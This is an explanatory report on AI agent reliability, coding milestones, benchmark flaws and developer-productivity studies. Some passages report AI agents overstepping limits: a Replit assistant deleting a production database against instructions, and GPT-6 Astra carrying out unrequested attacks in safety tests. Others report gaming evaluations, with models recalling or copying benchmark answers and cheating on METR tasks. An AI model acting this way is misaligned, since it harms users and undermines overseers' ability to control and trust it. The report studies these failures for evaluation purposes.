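Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average across reliability dimensions because an average hides rare but dangerous events. An agent that deletes a company's database on one task in a hundred, and otherwise behaves perfectly, has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0, the worst possible, which give it a safety score of 0.99. Averaging that with the other dimensions would make the agent look better, so they treat safety as a hard constraint instead. But the safety score is itself an average, and 0.99 looks excellent, so a useful constraint has to limit the worst kind of violation separately.

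### Results for 15 models

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other was the airline section of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 after other researchers found errors in 24. Each model attempted each task five times. The team also tested five rewordings of every instruction, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. Another language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

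Accuracy climbed steadily across these releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because agents have a fixed set of tools on τ-bench and the whole web on GAIA. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

While reliability rose slowly overall, its dimensions changed quite differently. Most models coped well with tool failures and format changes, but rewording the instructions hurt some of them much more. This is odd, since a person would find a broken tool harder to deal with than a casually phrased request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination didn't improve on GAIA, and for some of the newest models it got worse. The most accurate model on the tracker has a discrimination score of only 0.54. Four in five of its results are correct,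 but its stated confidence gives users almost no help in identifying the wrong ones.

Agents also tended to take similar actions from run to run, but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more.

The best outcome consistency was 0.87. With five runs per task, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04, so an average of 0.87 means that between 14% and 20% of tasks gave mixed results. For the least consistent model, at 0.55, the range is 47% to 70%. The top models succeed on 75% to 80% of tasks, and most of their failures are therefore on tasks they fail every time, which makes them considerably closer to agent B than to agent A.

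The headline comparison between reliability and accuracy is weaker than it looks, though. The two scores are on different scales, and a third of the reliability score is robustness, which could hardly rise because most models were already near the ceiling.

Reliability is also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. The two correlate at about 0.92 across the 15 models on the tracker, partly because of the Brier score. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.35 at 20% accuracy and 0.83 at 80%, nearly the whole range the team observed. Discrimination has stagnated, which is better evidence for their conclusion because a model can't improve that score just by succeeding more often.

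### Corrections and newer models

The study's figures have changed since its first version, in which a statistical error in the formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Early press reports therefore made agents look more erratic than they were. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the customer-service benchmark. These ratios predate the correction, and in the final version the gains are larger on the customer-service benchmark.

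The team also found that agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers in the task files or on websites that hosted copies, so it blocked these routes before testing newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. GPT-5.5's consistency depended heavily on the benchmark, at 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. The tracker does not yet cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models, so it is not known whether the pattern holds for the systems of late 2026.

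A second study, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), partly by the same researchers, found a more favourable pattern for consistency. It applied four of the metrics to CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. The researchers ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each. The most accurate model was also the most consistent, both in its results and in the amount of text it generated. However, the sample is small, and with an average success rate of 93%, consistency has to be fairly high anyway.

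The confidence reports were poor again. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but stated an average confidence of 32.1%, whereas nearly every model had been overconfident on τ-bench. Their confidence varied with the number of error messages they had encountered, which was unrelated to whether they eventually succeeded. No model did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. Because the bias changes direction with the task, a user can't correct for it as they could for consistent overconfidence.

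In *New Paper*, their blog post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan agree in principle with people who expect reliability to stop mattering once models are accurate enough. But they put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there, and expect each step, such as from 99% to 99.9%, to be about as hard as the one before.

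### From 50% to 99%

If METR's success curves hold at high success rates, they can be used to estimate how far agents are from such levels. Fortune (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that long tasks are hard because an error rate of 1% per step compounds like interest over 5,000 steps. If one error ruins the job, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps and is practically zero after 5,000. This calculation assumes that the agent never notices a mistake and goes back to fix it, but good agents now do this routinely.

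The philosopher Toby Ord turned the same idea into a model of time horizons in 2025. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, a single number determines the whole curve. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is always about 1/69 of it.

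Claude Opus 4.5 is a case where this goes badly wrong. On METR's old task suite, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The table compares Ord's model with the logistic curve that passes through both points.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
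| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The two curves agree at 50% and differ by a factor of more than 35 at 99%. Adding a second measured point still leaves the 99% horizon uncertain. A Weibull curve, which reliability engineers use when the failure rate changes over time, can also pass through both points, and it puts the 99% horizon at about 2.5 seconds. METR's data barely constrain any of these figures, and Opus 4.5 can certainly do some longer tasks 99% of the time.

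The early drop in success is probably due to differences between tasks. If some tasks of a given length are much harder for the agent than others, the hard ones lower the average success rate even among short tasks, and the easy ones raise it even among long ones. The combined curve then falls faster at first and more slowly later than Ord's model predicts, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Such an agent may be very dependable on particular kinds of work despite a very short 99% horizon, so a business should measure reliability on its own tasks.

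The choice of curve also affects forecasts. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.5, cutting the failure rate tenfold for tasks of a fixed length requires a horizon about 51 times as long. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes nearly two years. With a constant failure rate, the horizon needs to be only ten times as long, which takes about 13 months. On both curves, each tenfold cut, or extra nine of reliability, is roughly as hard as the last and takes one to two years. Going from 90% to 99.9% on a given kind of task would then take between two and four years. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that the curve keeps its shape where nobody has measured it.

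### Staying within authorised scope

An agent also fails if it gets the right result by doing something its user had not authorised. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts policy violations, unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, along with wrong answers. METR similarly scores cheating attempts as failures.

A violation can matter even when it does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller already knows the booking reference. The caller is the real customer and is happy, but the same shortcut would work for anyone who guessed a reference. Other violations do immediate harm, as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions not to.

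The tracker's compliance scores give a rough rate of unauthorised actions. The six models with the highest overall reliability broke a rule on between 1% and 6% of tasks, and the worst model on 33%. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is usually an arithmetic mistake rather than a decision to overstep, so the rate of unauthorised actions alone would be lower. For nine of the 15 models, however, the average violation was more severe than one the scoring system rates as medium.

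Tests of more capable models have produced higher rates in more dangerous settings. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in full simulation and with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary users would not see these rates. The rates also reflect skill as well as willingness, because failed attempts don't count. But the comparison suggests why staying within scope matters more as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it oversteps.

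OpenAI has since dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up the launch despite heavy competitive pressure, which is stronger evidence that reliability limits deployment than any benchmark score.

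How often agents overstep in everyday use remains unknown. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate rates from incident reports because the reports rarely record how many tasks the agents carried out without incident. They also cite experiments in which agents delegated work to one another in chains. In some arrangements, longer chains finished more tasks but broke more authorisation rules, so completion rates alone would have made the longer chains look better.

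### What a testable milestone would specify

*AI 2027* sets no threshold for its reliable-agent milestone. A testable version might give an agent 300 new software tasks that each take a skilled newcomer up to four hours, and run each task ten times. The agent would pass if it succeeded at least 99% of the time, took no irreversible action without permission, and needed no more than ten minutes of a person's time per task. The exact numbers are debatable, but leaving any of them out would let an unreliable agent pass.

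A definition of reliability must first state the range of tasks, because reliability has no meaning without one. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to agents because they may encounter any web page, tool or request, and their surroundings change constantly. A milestone can avoid this problem by restricting its claim to a defined kind of work. Pan and colleagues add that the evidence no longer holds once the model, its instructions or its tools change, so an agent that passes a test in March may need to retake it after an update in April.

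The number of tasks a test needs depends on the success rate it is meant to show. If an agent completes 299 different tasks in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is at least 99%. Showing a rate of at least 99.9% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tasks. The tasks must differ because if the test were one task run 299 times, agent B would have a 90% chance of passing. Testers can use new tasks to measure how widely an agent succeeds, and repeats to check whether it succeeds every time. They should also set the pass marks in advance and report the result for each one separately, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends, so that a good average can't make up for a poor safety result.

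Severe harm needs a much stricter limit, and testing alone can't show that an agent meets it. The target in aviation is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without an accident, so regulators also require flight software to behave deterministically and its makers to provide evidence of how they developed and checked it. Nobody can yet inspect a neural network's design in the same way.

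People can limit the damage an agent is able to cause. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, restricting its permissions as if it could not be trusted, and adding checks it cannot waive. Engineers also often have a second system check the first. If two systems each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 10,000 cases. But agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases, so a second copy adds much less protection than this.

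The amount of human checking belongs in the milestone because most agents still work under supervision. According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), the first systematic study of agents in production found that most ran only a handful of steps before a person intervened. The amount of checking needed depends heavily on discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. If an agent fails on 10 tasks in 100 and can flag the 20 riskiest, a person may need to check only those. If its confidence is no better than guessing, someone has to check all 100.

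A limit on human time also prevents an agent from earning a perfect record by asking for help on every task. That would otherwise be possible under the approach of Pan and colleagues, who count it as a success when an agent recognises that it can't support a conclusion and hands the decision to a person. Counting these handoffs as successes is sensible, since engineers have long preferred a system that stops safely to one that continues despite the risk of failure.

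## Superhuman coding: definition and benchmarks

In *AI 2027*, the milestone after reliable agents is the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic define it in the forecast that accompanies the scenario. A company has a superhuman coder if 5% of its computing power is enough to run 30 times as many coding agents as it has human research engineers, who write the code for its experiments. Each agent must also do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

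A company with 200 research engineers, for example, must be able to run 6,000 agents at once (30 × 200). Each agent does as much as 30 copies of the best engineer, so together they match 180,000 copies of the best engineer (6,000 × 30). A task that would take the best engineer a 40-hour week takes an agent 80 minutes.

The 5% limit restricts how much each agent can cost. If the company spent $10 billion a year on computing power, 5% would be $500 million, or about $83,000 a year for each of 6,000 agents. If each agent cost ten times as much, the company could run only 600, and it would not have a superhuman coder however good their code was.

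The speed requirement applies to how quickly a system finishes tasks, not how quickly it writes code. It is an average over the coding that AI research involves, including code in any researcher's specialist area. Research as a whole would speed up far less than coding. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times.

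### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project has since moved to a weaker milestone, the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the formal version used in the project's model, the AI system alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, is as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI.

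In the example above, an automated coder has to match 200 engineers working at their normal speed, while a superhuman coder has to match 180,000 copies of the best one. The superhuman coder therefore has to produce at least 900 times as much. The automated coder is still a high bar, because there are no human engineers to fill the gaps. A system that wrote 95% of a company's code superbly but could not write the other 5% might not qualify, if the rest of the work depended on it.

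The automated coder is also easier to observe than the superhuman coder. A company's managers can say whether they would rather give up their AI tools or their engineers. An outage of the tools shows them roughly how the engineers manage alone, though they are much less likely to test how the tools perform without the engineers. To verify a superhuman coder, someone would have to compare thousands of agents with the company's best engineer on every kind of code that AI research needs. In practice, people would probably infer that a system qualifies from separate measurements of task length, speed and price.

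### The gaps between a benchmark and the job

Each milestone that Lifland and Jurkovic placed between RE-Bench and the superhuman coder corresponds to a gap, something that a system able to saturate RE-Bench would still lack. Each test adds to the ones before it. The last three columns give median estimates of how many months each gap would take to cross at 2024's pace of progress. Two forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates.

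| Gap | Test | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 80% success on projects that take a person about a month and change up to 10,000 lines, with clear instructions and tests supplied | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Changes of more than 20,000 lines, in files that total more than 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without supplied tests | No tests, and only a vague description of what the project should deliver | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
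| Several interacting projects | Separate codebases that have to work together, such as one for training models and one for analysing data | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Company-specific skill | The exact projects that leading AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | A superhuman coder | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

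Most of these figures are informed guesses with wide ranges. Lifland's 80% range for work without supplied tests, for example, runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

The evidence of progress is strongest for task length. When Lifland and Jurkovic wrote in April 2025, the best model could do 15-minute tasks on METR's suite with 80% success. By early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could do four-hour tasks at the same success rate. Getting from 15 minutes to a working month of 160 hours takes a little over nine doublings, and models had completed four of them in about a year. Later models have probably gone further.

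A single long project from 2026 provides similar evidence. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, a model rebuilds a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a niche command. But one near-perfect program falls far short of showing 80% success on a wide variety of projects, and the benchmark doesn't test changes to existing code.

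A system that passed the month-long test might still be far from a superhuman coder. In a separate calculation, the two forecasters estimated what 80% horizon on METR's tasks would be enough to qualify if nobody measured the other gaps. Jurkovic's median was six weeks. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, because he thought METR's tasks leave out much of the real work.

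On the gotree project, Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Two to 17 weeks of human work is 80 to 680 hours, so the model was between 6 and 49 times as fast. At $100 an hour, an engineer would have cost between 32 and 270 times as much. The speed range includes the factor of 30 and the cost range exceeds it, but the comparison is with an ordinary engineer, and the best one would be faster. The advantage may also shrink on bigger jobs. A single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. If that program would take a person three months, the model was less than five times as fast.

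There is much less public evidence on **large codebases**. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that a system that could already handle month-long projects would need little further progress to handle them. The FutureSearch forecasters were less sure, partly because finding a fault in a huge program may be harder than writing new code of the same length as the fix. Benchmarks have done little to settle this. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of them give a model an existing codebase and ask only for a localised change, far short of the 20,000 lines in the forecast's test.

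Work without supplied tests looks like the hardest gap to close. Agents have relied heavily on feedback about how they are doing. On RE-Bench, they checked their score between 25 and 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs about 3 times. MirrorCode supplies this kind of feedback too, so the gotree result is not evidence that agents can do without it. Agents also did poorly when people marked their work for METR, which supports FutureSearch's view that working without supplied tests is the largest gap.

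The remaining gaps, **several interacting projects** and **company-specific skill**, are mostly visible inside AI companies. OpenAI's 46% completion rate on real research tasks of two to four hours reflects both gaps along with everything else that makes real work difficult, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

### Tests taken from repository histories

The best-known coding benchmarks are built from bug fixes on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. When a developer fixes a reported bug, the site keeps the report, the old code, the fix and usually some new tests. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2023, gives a model the report and the old code, and the model has to write a fix. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. The fix must pass all of them, both those that failed on the old code and those that already passed.

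This is an easy way to get thousands of real problems, but the developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and another correct fix may fail them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500 that looked fair. These became SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which nearly every AI company reported scores for its new models.

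The best score on SWE-bench Verified then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve from the description alone.

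Most of the faulty problems, 35.5% of those audited, had tests that required a detail the description never mentioned. One problem was to change Pylint, a program that checks Python code, in response to a bug report. The tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the report never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.

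OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about the problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem when given a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a developer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both a problem and its fix when given little more than an identification number. These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many.

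Later scores suggest that it was quite a lot. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that solved only the others would score about 84%. Yet Digital Applied (2026), a web agency that tracks the leaderboard, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June 2026. That score means failing only 25 problems, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. A good programmer can guess some unstated requirements from a project's conventions, but doing so on 57 problems would be remarkable. On one faulty problem, GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the missing requirement from the project's later release notes.

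OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Anthropic's models have since led the leaderboard, so OpenAI has some commercial interest in retiring the benchmark. But Epoch AI, which sells no models, also rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The benchmark also has no human score to compare with the models' results. Developers fixed every one of these bugs, but they wrote the tests to suit their own fixes, so their success is not a comparable score.

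OpenAI recommended that other companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI, a supplier of data and tests to AI developers, had published in September 2025. The benchmark uses the same method with longer tasks and a wider range of projects. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes it as resistant to contamination, with code that models had not yet seen. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

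In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which human-supervised AI agents and teams of five engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, the engineers' review found 249, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Some tasks had overly strict tests, or descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements, which makes scores too low. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which makes scores too high.

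An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and judged between 15% and 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's higher figure also includes tasks with weak tests, which are solvable. Without those, its two counts fall to roughly 23% and 25%, near the top of the independent audit's range.

If 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, the highest fair score is between 76% and 85%. The best models scored 80.3%, which is roughly at that limit, so SWE-bench Pro was saturated less than a year after its release. Some scores were also inflated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied the answers from the projects' histories.

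Both benchmarks failed because a bug report alone often does not determine a single right answer. It is part of a conversation between people who know the project and can ask each other what it means. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### Purpose-built tests

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks of this kind. An agent works in a terminal, where users type commands to a computer, and tests check the files it leaves behind. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues introduced version 2.0 in *Terminal-Bench*, with 89 tasks on which the best agents scored less than 65%. By the summer of 2026, the leading models scored around 80% on the slightly revised version 2.1. The Terminal-Bench team then released version 3.0, with 74 harder tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on the old version and 33.8% on the new one.

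Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, so leading models rarely run out of time. The Terminal-Bench team repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every current model family always solved them and two because their solutions had become public. A change in the first digit of the version number now means that testers have to rerun the agents, while a change in the second means that they only need to regrade the old answers. Updating the benchmark this way is probably better than leaving faulty tasks in place for two years, though it makes long-term trends harder to follow.

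In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The ranking means little, because the benchmark has only 66 tasks, each worth 1.5 points, and first and third place are two tasks apart. The rise from 34% on version 3.0 to 67% on version 4.0 doesn't measure improvement in agents alone, because the newer version has different time limits and repaired tasks.

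Terminal-Bench is also only partly a coding test. Its tasks include work in science, security, hardware and media, and some require a musical score or an engineering drawing. Agents can use the internet, and the organisers rely on telling them not to search for solutions, which they say works surprisingly well. A person wrote a solution to each task in version 2.0, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how many engineers could do them or how long they would need.

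MirrorCode is closer to a large software project. The agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs, which range from small utilities to programming language interpreters. It can run the original with any input and has the documentation and some example tests, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests on average, and a solution counts only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test.

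Epoch AI took steps to prevent cheating. It grades each solution on a separate system without the original program, so the solution can't pass its work on to the original. An agent that has memorised a table of expected outputs fails the hidden tests. In one check, the testers told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded. These safeguards are a strength, given how much trouble cheating caused for METR's horizon measurements in 2026.

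The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% at the benchmark's full release in mid-2026, and that every model failed the most complex programs. The developers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch AI's running leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and gives each attempt up to seven days, so its scores are not comparable with these.

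The main weakness is contamination, because the programs are open-source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they had memorized. Memorization therefore can't explain all of the results, but it may have helped. The human times are also estimates, and a range of 2 to 17 weeks for a single program is wide enough to change any conclusion about speed.

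### Abilities without a good test

All four benchmarks test whether code works when the agent submits it. Engineers also care whether other people can understand and change it later. MirrorCode compares only outputs, so an unreadable program could still get full marks.

Newer benchmarks have begun to measure code quality. SlopCodeBench, which Snorkel AI hosts, tracks how an agent's code deteriorates over 196 checkpoints in 36 problems. The top-ranked systems, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had "core" solve rates of 66% to 74% but "strict" rates of only 14% to 16%. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding-agent company Cognition, grades changes to real projects on whether a maintainer, the person responsible for the project, would accept them. This is a much better measure than whether the tests pass, but maintainers also accept code that they regret two years later, and no benchmark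 runs long enough to detect this.

Unclear requirements are harder still to test, because a fair automatic score needs a right answer fixed in advance. OpenAI's auditors counted tasks with incomplete descriptions as broken, which is correct for a benchmark. In a real job, incomplete descriptions are common, and the engineer is expected to ask for the missing details. Making a benchmark fairer therefore removes some of the difficulty of the actual work. An analysis quoted by Willison (2026), based on software engineers' accounts of their work, lists deciding what to build among the tasks that resist automation, along with checking the result and taking responsibility for it. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark of long projects with many exchanges between an agent and a user, is an attempt to restore some of this difficulty.

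A superhuman coder has to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer, but none of the four benchmarks includes a timed attempt by anyone of that standard. This is their biggest omission for the purposes of the definition. Programming contests such as the ICPC do compare AI systems with elite programmers, but only on short puzzles.

An agent's measured speed advantage depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. Lifland and Jurkovic cite a finding that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix problems in METR's code. An agent 30 times as fast as such a contractor would be only about 2 to 6 times as fast as someone who knew the code. An AI company could make a fairer comparison with little extra effort by giving its agents jobs that its best engineers had already finished and timing the agents.

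## Coding ability in real software work

Benchmarks test agents on tasks prepared in advance, so a rising score doesn't show that software developers are getting more done. Researchers can't observe the same work done both with and without AI, so some have randomly chosen which tasks are done with AI, and others have compared developers with their own past work or with similar developers. The results range from a slowdown to nearly three times as much coding activity, partly because some studies measure hours and others count changes to code or finished products.

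### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

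Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Developers with AI therefore worked at 0.84 times the speed of those without it (1/1.19). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting an average cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

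Random assignment makes it unlikely that the easier tasks all ended up in the AI group. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they also couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. But a trial of 16 people in one unusual setting is weak evidence about other settings. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say that AI may well help in other settings, and that later models might help even in this one.

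The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the models are long out of date. It still matters that these developers thought they were about 25% faster when they were slower, because it means people's own estimates of how much AI helps them are weak evidence.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR started a larger study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

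METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A study can miss a large gain if developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take an hour each with or without AI, and two that each take two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 48 hours to 12, but if the developer withholds the last two tasks, the measured gain is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

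Time savings can also overstate the benefit. A developer may take on a 20-hour job because AI has cut it to two hours. Counting that as 18 hours saved is generous, because nobody would have done the job without AI. Even if every developer followed the rules, a trial like this would not measure how much more valuable their work had become.

METR is considering other designs, such as setting the tasks itself or assigning each developer to use AI on either every task or none. The second design would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but it would discourage even more of them from joining.

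### Doubling output at one company

Researchers can avoid the recruitment problem by studying people who are free to use AI as they like. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. Pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

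To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This removes the effects of stable differences between people and of anything that affected the whole company at once. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use seen in April 2026. About 12% came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with use.

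The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. Two stricter methods estimate an average gain after adoption of only 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

The company's data don't show that better models caused the gain, either, even though benchmark scores and output both rose during the study. Output rose around each of the three major model releases in that time, but He and colleagues found an equally large effect when they ran the same analysis on an imaginary release in August 2025.

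People may be tempted to game a public target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%.

Merging had also become an easier test to pass. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over the work that people no longer did. The rate at which changes were undone stayed steady, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would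 miss code that works today and is hard to change in two years.

Review is also less common for AI-assisted code in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review by another person, and the rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it.

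By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company. Output only doubled, though that share might suggest a tenfold gain. AI companies publish similar shares for their own code, but these are a poor guide to how much their output has grown.

Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits the slowdown that METR found in mature projects. Newer codebases also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

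### From code to product

More pull requests are only useful if they lead to more or better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI from lines of code to finished releases, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI now use it privately. The main risk is that developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching on activity in the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

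The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

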